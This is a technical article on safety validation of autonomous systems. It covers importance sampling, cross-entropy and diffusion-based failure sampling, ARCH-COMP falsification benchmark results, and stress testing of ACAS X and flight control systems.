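Suppose that each gust really pushes the small vehicle upwards with probability 0.5, but the engineer simulates gusts that do so with probability 0.9. The failing sequence now has a probability of 0.9²², so about 9.85% of runs fail. Each failing run has a weight of 0.5²² / 0.9²², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying this weight by the simulated failure rate gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the true failure probability. With 1,000 runs, the engineer would see about 98 failures and estimate the probability with a standard error of about 10%. Random sampling would need about 460 million runs for the same precision.

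The ideal proposal is the distribution of the failures. Here it would make every gust push upwards, so each run would fail with a weight of exactly 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and a single run would give the failure probability. But to construct this proposal, an engineer would already have to know all the disturbances that cause failures.

A poor proposal can be worse than none. Suppose the vehicle also fails if x reaches −9. The true failure probability doubles to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, but if upward gusts have probability 0.9, a run with 22 downward gusts occurs only once in 10²² runs. The formula is still correct on average, because that one run would have a weight of 2.4 × 10¹⁵. In practice the engineer never sees such a run, and so estimates half the true probability while still calculating a standard error of about 10%. Finding no failures is also less reassuring than it would be with random sampling, and even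 ten thousand runs without a failure are almost no evidence of safety if the proposal mostly pushes the vehicle away from failure.

### Learning the proposal

The cross-entropy method improves the proposal in rounds. Each round simulates a batch of runs from the current proposal, selects those closest to failure, such as the 10% with the lowest robustness scores, and adjusts the proposal to make the selected runs more probable. The rounds continue until the selected runs are failures. The method is named after the quantity it minimises, the average of −log q(w) over the failures. For the small vehicle with only its upper limit, the only adjustable number in the proposal is the probability of an upward gust, and each round raises it.

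When the vehicle can fail in both directions, a single probability of an upward gust is not enough to describe the failures. Half of the failing runs contain only upward gusts and half only downward ones, so the best-fitting probability is 0.5, which is the same as random sampling. In a small batch, one direction may dominate by chance, and the next proposal then produces fewer runs in the other.

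In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested the cross-entropy method on a simulated pendulum that could fall to the left or to the right. The method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average. Ten repetitions gave almost the same wrong estimate, so their agreement would have misled an engineer who did not know the true probability.

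Delecki and colleagues instead trained a neural network to choose the proposal for each time step from the system's current state. For the small vehicle, such a proposal could push away from zero with probability 0.9, whichever side the vehicle is on. About 11% of runs would then fail, half at each limit. This also makes the problem smaller. In their largest example, a disturbance sequence contains 1,200 numbers, but the network only maps 13 state variables to a distribution over six disturbances.

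To train the network, the method keeps a collection of runs and tries to replace each one with a new run from the current proposal. It always accepts a new run with a higher weight, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of its weight to the old run's. Since nearly all early runs are safe and would have zero weight, the method gives partial weight to runs that come close to failure. It then adjusts the network to make the runs in the collection more probable and repeats the process.

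Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials, as a share of the true failure probability.

| Simulated system | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 9% |

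The reference probabilities came from ten million random runs, which would have included only about 200 failures for the pendulum. The pendulum's reference value therefore has a standard error of about 7%, so this experiment cannot distinguish an error of 6% from no error.

### Few inputs and slow simulations

If a few numbers describe the disturbance, a statistical model can replace most of the simulations. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a Gaussian process that predicts the chance of failure for each possible input. It can learn from runs that report only pass or fail. In each round, the method simulates three new inputs:

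- one where the prediction is most uncertain;
- one near the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs;
- one drawn at random from the predicted failures, in proportion to their probability in operation.

The first two choices favour inputs that are likely in operation, but this preference fades over time. At the end, the method evaluates the model on a fine grid and adds up the probabilities of the inputs where the model predicts failure.

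Moss and colleagues tested how much each choice contributes, using a function with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs. Sampling only predicted failures made 71% of the runs fail, but the estimated failure probability was wrong by 22%. Choosing only uncertain inputs made 4% of the runs fail and reduced the error to 4%. Combining all three choices gave the lowest error, 3.6%. A method that finds many failures can therefore be poor at estimating how common they are, because it keeps sampling regions it has already explored.

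The method was also tested on a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The inputs were the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure meant that the network did not detect the runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 simulated images, while random sampling would have found about six. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58%. Random sampling would need about 17,000 images to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. The true probability for this system is unknown, but the method's errors were below 1% on three test functions with known answers. The company developing the aircraft was using the results to supplement its application for FAA certification.

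The method becomes harder to use as input variables are added, because the grid grows exponentially, as it does in reachability analysis. Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive forms of importance sampling for problems with many input variables. The estimate also leaves out any small failure region that lies between the simulated inputs.

### Sampling the whole range of failures

Engineers who want to repair a system need examples of every common kind of failure. If they knew the probability v(s) of failing from each state s, they could generate such examples directly, by drawing each disturbance with probability

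p(x | s) × v(next state) / v(s).

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer prove that runs generated in this way always fail, and that each failure appears in proportion to its probability. In the small vehicle's original version, an upward gust doubles the probability of failure if all earlier gusts were also upward. The formula therefore gives the next upward gust a probability of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Dynamic programming calculates v by working backwards from the failures. For the left turn with one other car, this was feasible on a coarse grid, and 17% of the generated runs ended in a collision. With four other cars, the grid would have been far too large, so the method solved a separate two-car problem for each of them and used a trained neural network to combine the results. Collisions then occurred in 22% of runs, compared with 0.11% for random sampling. In one collision, an approaching car signalled a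 turn but went straight on, and the car under test pulled out in front of it. This is a mistake real drivers make. To limit the computation, only one of the other cars could deviate from its normal behaviour at each step, so the method could not find collisions in which two drivers make mistakes at the same moment.

More recent methods use diffusion models, neural networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to them. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains one to generate disturbance sequences with a requested robustness score. The method first trains the network on randomly sampled sequences. It then repeatedly requests sequences with lower scores, simulates them, and retrains the network on the lowest-scoring ones until enough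 of them cause failures.

A simulated lunar lander missed its pad in about one in 1.8 million runs. Collecting around a thousand of these failures by random sampling took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. The diffusion method used 100,000 runs and took about seven hours. After training, 67% of its sequences caused failures, and these resembled 88% of the failures found by random sampling. With adaptive stress testing, 91% of sequences caused failures, but these resembled only 3% of the randomly sampled failures because the method kept returning variations of the same one. The cross-entropy method found no failures.

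Adaptive stress testing looks for a single failure, so low coverage is expected. Engineers who repair what it finds should therefore run it again from different starting points before assuming that nothing else is wrong.

That method always started from the same initial situation. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to a car entering an intersection, where the positions and speeds of both vehicles vary. They trained a separate model for each direction from which the other car could come. For the safest direction, random sampling had needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions.

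Neither version guarantees that the generated failures occur in the right proportions, because the network trains on its own output and no training step corrects for the difference between that output and the disturbance model. Engineers can check the proportions against failures from random sampling, but only if random sampling finds enough of them. The rarest failure in all these comparisons had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so engineers can only extrapolate how well the methods work near the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures.

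### Harm and errors in the disturbance model

The most likely failure may not be the one that causes the most expected harm. Adaptive stress testing gives every failure the same reward R, so it would return a frequent scrape against a kerb before a rarer collision with a cyclist. Adding the logarithm of the harm to R would make the total reward rank failures by probability times harm. The engineer would need only a rough estimate of the harm, since an error of a factor of two would seldom change which failure ranks first.

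Errors in the disturbance model are harder to deal with, because every method here uses the model to determine which failures are likely. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a bell curve, and warn that their results depend heavily on such choices. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise high enough to produce a reasonable number of failures, so their probabilities describe the test problem and not a real car. Errors can also make failures look too likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* found near-collisions in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Such near-collisions are even rarer in reality than in the model, which leaves out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic.

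With importance sampling, an engineer can test how much the estimate depends on the disturbance model without running new simulations. The model affects the estimate only through the weights, so the engineer can replace it and recalculate them. For example, the 1,000 runs of the small vehicle with an upward probability of 0.9 can be reused for gusts that are persistent instead of independent. If gusts repeat the last direction nine times out of ten, the weight of each failure rises from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.56, and the same runs give the correct failure probability of 5.5%. This works as long as the proposal produced enough of the failures that the new model makes likely. Reweighting cannot account for a kind of failure that never appeared in the runs, even if the new model makes it likely.

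## Benchmark experiments comparing search with random sampling

Adversarial search is worth the extra effort only if it finds failures that random sampling would miss or take much longer to find. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares the two on many systems. Eight tools took part in 2026, and the simulated systems included a car's transmission, a line of five cars, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and an F-16. Khandait and colleagues list the tools' results beside those of uniform random sampling, which draws each number describing a disturbance with equal probability across its range.

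Each team ran its tool ten times on each specification. A trial ended at the first counterexample or after 1,500 simulations, except that CRLFal stopped after 100. The teams used their own computers, so the competition compares numbers of simulations rather than computing time. One of the organisers checked the submitted counterexamples with a separate program, which tests whether the inputs were allowed and whether the run violated the specification. The program did not support the F-16 or five synthetic systems, and it rejected some valid results for trivial reasons. For example, one system required the throttle to stay below 61.2 degrees, and values just under this limit became exactly 61.2 when the teams exported them to a file.

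The competition has two formats for disturbances. In the fixed format, every tool searches the same set of signals, which stay constant for a few seconds and then jump. In the free format, each team decides how many control points to use and how to join them. A tool can do well there because its team chose curves that happen to suit the failure.

### Easy and hard failures

The table covers three specifications. The engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, and the last two of the five cars must regularly keep a gap of at least 8. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials.

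| Method | Format | Engine speed | Car speed | Gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | free | 10 (7.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Random sampling | fixed | 10 (18.8) | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | free | 10 (17.2) | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | free | 10 (179.2) | 0 | 2 (618) |
| ConBO-LS | free | 10 (9.7) | 0 | 0 |
| FalCAuN | free | 10 (128) | 10 (448) | 10 (474), not confirmed |
| ForeSee | both | 7 (52.4) | 8 (472.6) | 8 (522.8) |
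| CRLFal | fixed | 10 (20.7) | 10 (30.7) | 8 (43.6) |
| GLLMPro | fixed | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | no result |

In the free format, random sampling made the engine exceed its limit after 7.6 runs on average, fewer than any tool in the table. About one random drive in eight violates this specification, so a trial ends before a search can learn much from earlier runs. The difference between 7.6 and 9.7 could easily be chance, because an average over ten such trials has a standard error of about a third of its value. ATheNA's average of 179 is too high to explain that way. Its simulated annealing can spend many runs near a safe starting point, while random sampling chooses each drive independently of the last.

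Many of the competition's specifications are this easy. In the free format, random sampling succeeded in all ten trials on 12 of them, and the Bayesian search ConBO-LS needed more simulations than random sampling on 11 of those 12. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it had to share 1,500 simulations among all the specifications of a system. But an engineer who expects frequent failures may as well start with random runs, which also provide an estimate of the failure probability if drawn from the disturbance model.

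Random sampling never broke the car's speed limit in 15,000 runs, so by the 3/n rule fewer than one random drive in 5,000 would break it. Even full throttle throughout takes the car only to 120.2, just over the limit, so the failures lie in a corner of the disturbance set. Corners occupy very little of a set with many dimensions. If five of the numbers that describe a drive each had to be within 5% of a given end of its range, only one random drive in 3.2 million would qualify.

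CRLFal found the corner in about 31 runs and GLLMPro in one, but an engineer could have found it in at most four by trying every combination of holding each pedal at one of its two limits for the whole drive. FalCAuN benefits from a similar restriction, because it tries only three throttle positions (0, 50 and 100) and two brake positions (0 and 325). Uniform random sampling is a weak baseline here because even a simple search can beat it.

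The results on the gap specification are better evidence for search. The specification requires that, at any moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 between the last two cars begins within the next 30 seconds. To violate it, a driver who controls only the first car must make that gap drop below 8 at least once every five seconds for 35 seconds. Random sampling never found a violation in either format. CRLFal found one in eight of ten trials, with a budget of only 100 runs.

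The averages in these tables leave out unsuccessful trials, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. Another specification for the five cars requires every gap to exceed 7.5 for 50 seconds. In the fixed format, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations and random sampling 397, but ATheNA succeeded in only three trials and random sampling in six. If each unsuccessful trial counts as 1,500 simulations, ATheNA used about 3,500 simulations per failure found, and random sampling about 1,400.

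Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. The tools work in very different ways, several teams entered only some of the specifications, and some tools need lengthy tuning for each experiment. The totals also leave out the work of tuning. For example, FlexiFal's developers used trial and error to make its initial data set as small as they could while the tool still succeeded.

### Language models and signal names

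In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published results for LLM-Falsifier on 21 of the competition's specifications, in the free format. They ran ten trials on each specification, limiting each trial to 100 simulations to save money, and compared the results with those of the 2025 entrants. They ranked tools by number of successful trials, then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 specifications, tying on two of them. On six of the 14, its first simulation was a counterexample in every trial. It found no failure on four others: two about gear changes, one about a neural network that positions a magnet, and the one for the steam condenser.

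The *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FReaK, the strongest competitor, falsified all 21 specifications in every trial. On the four that LLM-Falsifier failed to falsify, FReaK needed between 2 and 45 simulations on average, so LLM-Falsifier's smaller budget of 100 simulations is not a good explanation for those failures. The budget may have mattered for the specification on the gap between the last two cars, where LLM-Falsifier succeeded in five trials and FReaK needed 177 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier is often faster than FReaK but less reliable.

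The signal names in LLM-Falsifier's prompt are a fair advantage for an engineer who wants to find failures, because real projects have named signals. Other entrants also used outside knowledge. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered each system and wrote a separate score for every specification. This is far more help than a few names, yet ATheNA never got the car above 120.

The comparison is not fair evidence that language models are better at numerical search. On an easier version of the magnet specification, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one trial out of ten. Random sampling needed 39 runs on average, so it would succeed in about 93% of trials with a budget of 100. GLLMPro, which had the full budget of 1,500, also did worse than random sampling on some specifications. In the fixed format, GLLMPro falsified one of the five-car specifications in seven of ten trials, after 251 simulations on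 average, while random sampling falsified the same specification in all ten, after 37.

The answers may also have been in the language models' training data. The benchmarks are public, and the competition's reports briefly describe ATheNA's hint for each specification. For the speed limit, the hint is to keep the throttle high and the brake low. A model could repeat this from its training data without working it out. Performance dropped without the signal names, but this does not rule out memorisation, because a model would also need the names to match the problem to a memorised answer. A new system with meaningful signal names would be a better test.

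The names in the prompt do not explain every success. LLM-Falsifier violated six specifications at the first attempt, and one of them concerns the magnet. A smaller model also violated that one at the first attempt when its prompt contained neither the names nor the specification, so an ordinary first guess must be enough to violate it.

### How much damage an adaptive adversary does

Ghai and colleagues measured the cost that disturbances cause instead of counting violations. They generated 11 random linear systems, each with four state variables, and ran them for 200 steps from ten starting points. They tested three controllers: a linear-quadratic regulator (which minimises average cost), an adaptive controller, and an H-infinity controller (which guards against the worst case). They compared their adaptive adversary with random noise, sine waves, a simpler adaptive method that follows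 the slope of the cost, and the worst disturbance predicted by H-infinity theory. All disturbances had the same size limit at each step, except Gaussian noise, which was slightly larger on average.

| Disturbance | Average-cost controller | Adaptive controller | H-infinity controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghai and colleagues' adversary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H-infinity disturbance | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
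| Slope-following adversary | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Sine waves | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Random directions | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Each score is relative to the most damaging disturbance in its column, so a score of 1 does not mean that the adversary found the worst case. Against the controller designed for average cost, Gaussian noise scored less than half as high as the best adversary. An engineer who tested this controller only with noise would greatly underestimate the cost that a disturbance of similar size can produce. The difference was smaller for the H-infinity controller, as expected of a design that gives up some average performance to limit the worst case.

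These results provide less evidence about the value of adapting during a run. The H-infinity disturbance, which follows a fixed rule, did almost as well as the new adversary, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation in the results. In the experiments, the new adversary also used the H-infinity disturbance, adding its learned disturbance to it. Most of its advantage over noise therefore seems to come from knowing the system's equations.

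Adapting was more useful in a drone simulation. Ghai and colleagues let each method choose a new wind around a simulated quadcopter every quarter of a second. For the methods that needed equations, they fitted a linear approximation of the drone near hover to data from the simulator. Strong updrafts and downdrafts did the most damage. Against a simple controller supplied with the simulator, the H-infinity disturbance worked nearly as well as the adaptive adversary. Against PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, it was much less effective because PX4 compensated for the vertical gusts. The adaptive adversary changed its disturbances in response and remained effective, while the slope-following method did poorly.

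Each method had only 14 or 15 runs with each controller, and a high cost does not necessarily mean a crash. The drone experiment is evidence that a fixed adversary can underestimate the damage wind could do to a good autopilot, but it does not show whether PX4 is unsafe.

### When a search finds nothing

No entrant in the 2026 competition falsified the specification for the steam condenser. A neural network controls this system, and the specification requires the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. FReaK did not take part in 2026, but in 2025 it had found violations in all ten free-format trials, after 45 simulations on average. The organisers had not changed the system between the two competitions, so the 2026 results do not show that it meets the specification.

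Khandait and colleagues also list no violation of this specification in the fixed format in 2025, so it may hold for all signals that format allows. In the free format, other tools may have missed the failure because their searches were worse or because their curves could not represent the disturbance that causes it.

A tool can also miss a failure that is easy to find. One transmission specification requires the car's speed to stay below 65 for 20 seconds whenever the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. In the free format, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, after 185 runs on average. ARIsTEO found one in all ten trials in 2025 but in none in 2026. Chance cannot plausibly explain the change, and both reports describe the same tool settings. An engineer who relied only on the 2026 search would have approved a system that random sampling shows to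 be faulty.

Random sampling has an advantage over search when it finds no failures, because the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound on the failure probability under the distribution the runs were drawn from. The rule does not apply to an optimiser's runs, because they are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) argues that falsification tools cannot contribute to certification until they can support some conclusion after an unsuccessful search.

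### Part-X and its zero bounds

Part-X estimates the falsification volume, the share of the disturbance set that leads to failure. It divides the set into boxes and simulates at least 20 disturbances in each box before relying on a Gaussian process to predict the score there. It classifies a box as safe if the predicted score minus a margin of error is above zero throughout the box, and as failing if the predicted score plus the margin is below zero throughout. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process.

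In the 2026 results, Part-X was the only method that gave bounds on this volume. For several specifications, its lower and upper 95% bounds were both zero, although other tools had found failures. In the free format, this conflict may arise only because the tools searched different curves. For example, FReaK needed an average of nine simulations to violate the first-gear specification with smooth curves, while Part-X found no violation and gave bounds of zero. The two may have used different numbers of control points.

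The fixed format rules out this explanation. For the gap between the last two cars, Part-X again found no failures and gave bounds of zero, whereas FReaK had found failures in all ten trials in 2025, and ForeSee and CRLFal each found them in eight trials in 2026. The failure region may be tiny. The smallest nonzero bounds in the results are whole multiples of one in a million, which suggests rounding, so a printed zero could mean any share below about one in two million. Random sampling found no failure in 15,000 runs, which is consistent with a share that small. The other tools could still find the region because they used scores to guide their search.

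Part-X's bounds were also zero for the second-gear specification, which differs from the first-gear one only in the gear, even though Part-X found a failure in every trial, after 67 runs on average. A tiny failure region cannot explain this result. In the fixed format, random sampling took 74 runs on average to violate the specification, so about 1.3% of the set leads to failure.

The way Part-X works suggests two likely causes. Its guarantee assumes that the score is smooth within small regions, that the settings of the Gaussian process are known, and that the model passes a check against the initial samples. But scores for the gear specifications are flat over large regions and then jump. If 1.3% of a box leads to failure, there is a 76% chance that 20 random disturbances in it are all safe, and they may all have the same score. The model's estimated variance is then zero, so it predicts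 that score everywhere in the box with no margin of error, and Part-X classifies the box as safe. Part-X returns to classified boxes, but it samples more often from those where the model predicts some chance of failure, and here the model predicts none.

The other likely cause is how Part-X adds up the volume. In the version Pedrielli and colleagues describe, Part-X counts only the boxes it has classified as failing. If a box still contains both safe and failing disturbances when the simulations run out, it adds nothing to the total, even if Part-X has found a failure in it. This is likely to happen when many numbers describe the disturbance. With 2,000 simulations and at least 20 new ones for each undecided box, Part-X can examine at most about 100 boxes. The fixed format describes the pedals of the first car with 40 numbers, and halving each range once would produce about a trillion boxes.

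Part-X can also greatly overestimate the volume. For another of the five-car specifications, in the free format, its bounds were 48% and 100%, yet it needed 24 simulations on average to find a failure. Part-X begins by spreading 20 disturbances evenly over the set, so if at least 48% of the set led to failure, a trial would usually find a failure within the first two or three simulations.

Khandait and colleagues report the bounds without analysing them. Until someone explains these contradictions, an engineer should not treat a zero from Part-X as evidence that a system is safe. The second-gear specification could be used to test any method of this kind, because random sampling gives a good independent estimate of the specification's failure volume. Engineers can create similar tests for their own systems by planting faults of known frequency and checking whether the search finds them.

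## Simulation studies of aircraft, launchers and ships

Engineers have also searched for failures in systems that were about to enter service. The best-documented case is ACAS X, which the FAA developed to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or level off about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how each system chooses its advice. TCAS projects both aircraft along straight lines and applies a long list of rules. ACAS X looks up the expected penalty for each advisory in a table and picks the advisory with the lowest. Its designers calculated the table by dynamic programming, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Because ACAS X minimises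 an average penalty, its designers had good reason to search separately for rare failures.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Simulations count NMACs instead of collisions because they can then treat each aircraft as a point. Fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

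The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carried it, and about 62 if both did and their pilots obeyed. These factors correspond to risk ratios of about 0.12 and 0.016.

Both probabilities depend on an encounter model, which is a disturbance model for the way aircraft fly when they are close together. To build the models for ACAS X, researchers picked out encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and fitted two Bayesian networks to them. These networks record how the probability of each variable depends on the others, so they preserve links such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. Simulations draw the starting positions and speeds from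 the first network and the changes at each time step from the second. If air traffic controllers are directing both aircraft, they sample the two paths jointly, because the controllers' instructions make the paths depend on each other.

With such a model, random sampling can compare two systems precisely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* cites a study of almost six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS X, a reduction of 20%. On two other sets of encounters, the reductions were 17% and 54%.

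### Fifteen months of tuning

A collision-avoidance system could lower its NMAC rate by alerting pilots at the slightest sign of danger. But nuisance alerts distract pilots and make them distrust the system, which protects them only if they follow its advice. The designers of ACAS X had to choose the costs in its table so that it alerted early enough without alerting too often.

The team simulated a version of the logic, measured its safety and its alerts, changed it by hand or with an optimiser, and simulated it again. Katz and colleagues report that this process took 15 months. Engineers can use a surrogate model to avoid repeating the full set of simulations after every change. They also have to decide how many extra alerts a given gain in safety is worth, and regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations may disagree about this.

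In a set of 293,101 encounters, the resulting system issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS and reversed its own advice 556 times, compared with 1,029 for TCAS. Random sampling suited this work because the designers needed to know how often each outcome occurred.

### Searching ACAS X for near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues, who were part of the team that validated ACAS X, used adaptive stress testing to look for likely near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in its prototypes. They drew 100 starting situations for two aircraft from the encounter model and ran 2,000 simulations from each. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. It found an NMAC from 18 of the starting situations. For the other 82, nobody knows whether the search missed an NMAC or none was possible.

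Most of the NMACs had several causes. In one, the two aircraft were turning towards each other and passed through the same altitude just after the system had told one pilot to climb. Pilots in the simulator take five seconds to respond to a first advisory, so by the time this pilot began to climb, the aircraft was already below the other one. The system then reversed its advice, but too late. In other cases, a pilot manoeuvred strongly against the advice during those five seconds, or one aircraft turned sharply while the other descended fast.

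In the three-aircraft tests, the aircraft started on a circle, all heading for the centre, and the search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from 25 of 100 starting situations. Some of these revealed a real design problem. Collision-avoidance systems coordinate in pairs by sending messages such as "do not climb". An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In these NMACs, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same advisory, so none moved out of the way.

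Lee and colleagues reported this to the ACAS X developers and learned that the problem was already known and that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. The search had therefore found a genuine fault, though a known one, without being directed to it. The 25% figure does not measure how often such NMACs happen, because three aircraft rarely converge on one point.

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that one system handled and the other did not. They searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. In 28 of these runs, ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not, while the reverse happened in 39. Several runs could come from the same starting situation, so it is better to count the situations, which numbered 10 and 22 respectively. These counts favour ACAS X, as the random simulations did, but they are small and depend on how well the search worked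 on each system.

The individual encounters are more useful than the totals. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS gave both pilots early advice and kept the aircraft apart, but ACAS X issued its advice to level off too late for the climbing pilot. In another encounter, where only ACAS X prevented an NMAC, TCAS first gave advice just as the aircraft were crossing in altitude, and following it brought them closer together. TCAS then reversed the advice, but the pilots responded late, so the aircraft crossed in altitude twice more and had an NMAC at the third crossing.

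The developers could have made ACAS X alert earlier in such cases, but it would then have given more nuisance alerts everywhere else. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the encounters are, and Lee and colleagues judged that all the NMACs that occurred only with ACAS X would be very rare in operation. They support this with probability densities, which range from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁹ in their examples. Unlike a probability, a density depends on the units used. It also tends to shrink or grow with each time step, so it is a poor guide to rarity when encounters differ in length.

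### A limited comparison with random sampling

Lee and colleagues gave adaptive stress testing and random sampling equal computing time on a laptop. From 100 starting situations, adaptive stress testing found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit rose, while random sampling found none at any limit.

This is good evidence that the search is better than random sampling at finding an NMAC from a *given* starting situation. But random sampling would have been a stronger baseline if it could also change the starting situation. If the six million encounters in the earlier study counted equally, ACAS X had about 1,000 NMACs among them. At that rate, 200,000 encounters with a new starting situation each time would contain about 35 NMACs, while the main two-aircraft search found 18 in 200,000 runs. This comparison is rough because the rate comes from a later prototype and perhaps from different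 assumptions about sensors and pilots.

The simulator also limited what either method could find. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed advisories after a fixed delay. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instructions contradicted TCAS. A search in which pilots always obey advisories could not have found that failure.

### A flight management system

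A flight management system is the computer that plans an aircraft's route and guides its autopilot. Its trajectory predictor turns a list of waypoints into a path of straight lines and arcs. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested the predictor of a commercial system under development. A run failed if the predicted length of an arc differed by more than ten feet from the length calculated from the arc's radius and angle.

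The disturbances were the positions of 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the wind at each waypoint. The developers usually tested routes from a navigation database, so Moss and colleagues included that method in the comparison. Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures | Run of first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random waypoints | 5 | 128 |
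| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The count of 4,394 failures greatly overstates what the developers learned. After about 500 runs, adaptive stress testing began to repeat earlier failures with small changes. Many failures in the study had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row. Only adaptive stress testing found a second kind, more useful to engineers, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example they were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about three nautical miles beyond its proper end.

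The reward also steered the search away from mild failures, so a fault that caused only small errors could go unnoticed. A failing run scored 100 × (log-probability − miss distance), where the miss distance is negative and becomes more negative as the error in the arc grows. A failure with a log-probability of −100 and a miss distance of −50 would score −5,000, far below most safe runs. With a miss distance of −1,000, it would score 90,000.

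Moss and colleagues conclude that adaptive stress testing found failures about ten times as likely as those found by random sampling. This is uncertain because their formula divides one log-probability by another, and when both are negative, a higher ratio means a less likely failure. The published value for the cross-entropy method, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, looks more like a ratio of probabilities, so the formula may be a misprint. Even if it is, the comparison is based on five failures found by random sampling.

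The database routes produced no failures, so fewer than about one in 1,700 such routes should fail. The faults would matter mainly if crews or other software could enter unusual waypoints. Moss and colleagues say engineers would have to run each case on the complete flight management system to find out how such an error would affect a flight.

### Clearing a fighter's control system

Before a new flight control system may fly, its engineers must show that it keeps the aircraft within limits at every permitted speed and altitude, even if their model of the aircraft is slightly wrong. This is called clearance. Traditionally, engineers simulate the aircraft at a grid of flight conditions with the uncertain parameters set to extreme values.

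In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén compared such a grid with two searches on ADMIRE, a simulation model of a generic fighter. In each run, a simulated pilot made a fixed series of stick movements that the aircraft maker Saab had devised to provoke a loss of control. The searches looked for the highest angle of attack and, separately, the highest load factor, the number of times its own weight the aircraft has to support.

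| Inputs varied | Method | Runs per search | Highest angle of attack | Highest load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grid | 30 | 22.5° | 8.1 |
| 2 | Genetic algorithm | about 730 | 22.9° | 8.5 |
| 2 | Simulated annealing | 317 | 22.9° | 8.5 |
| 7 | Grid | 2,160 | 30.1° | 9.5 |
| 7 | Genetic algorithm | about 730 | 33.3° | 9.9 |
| 7 | Simulated annealing | 392 | 33.2° | 9.8 |
| 16 | Simulated annealing | 716 | 38.0° | 11.1 |

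A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and mutates them, and favours the worst cases when it selects the next generation. When only speed and altitude varied, the searches used at least ten times as many runs as the grid and found only slightly worse cases, so they had no clear advantage. With seven inputs, simulated annealing used less than a fifth of the grid's runs and still found a worse case.

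The grid search performed better than it appears to in the table. It found the same worst combination of the five uncertain parameters as the genetic algorithm, with every parameter at an end of its range. The genetic algorithm gained its extra three degrees only by using a speed and altitude between the grid points. Refining the grid around its worst point could have recovered most of that difference.

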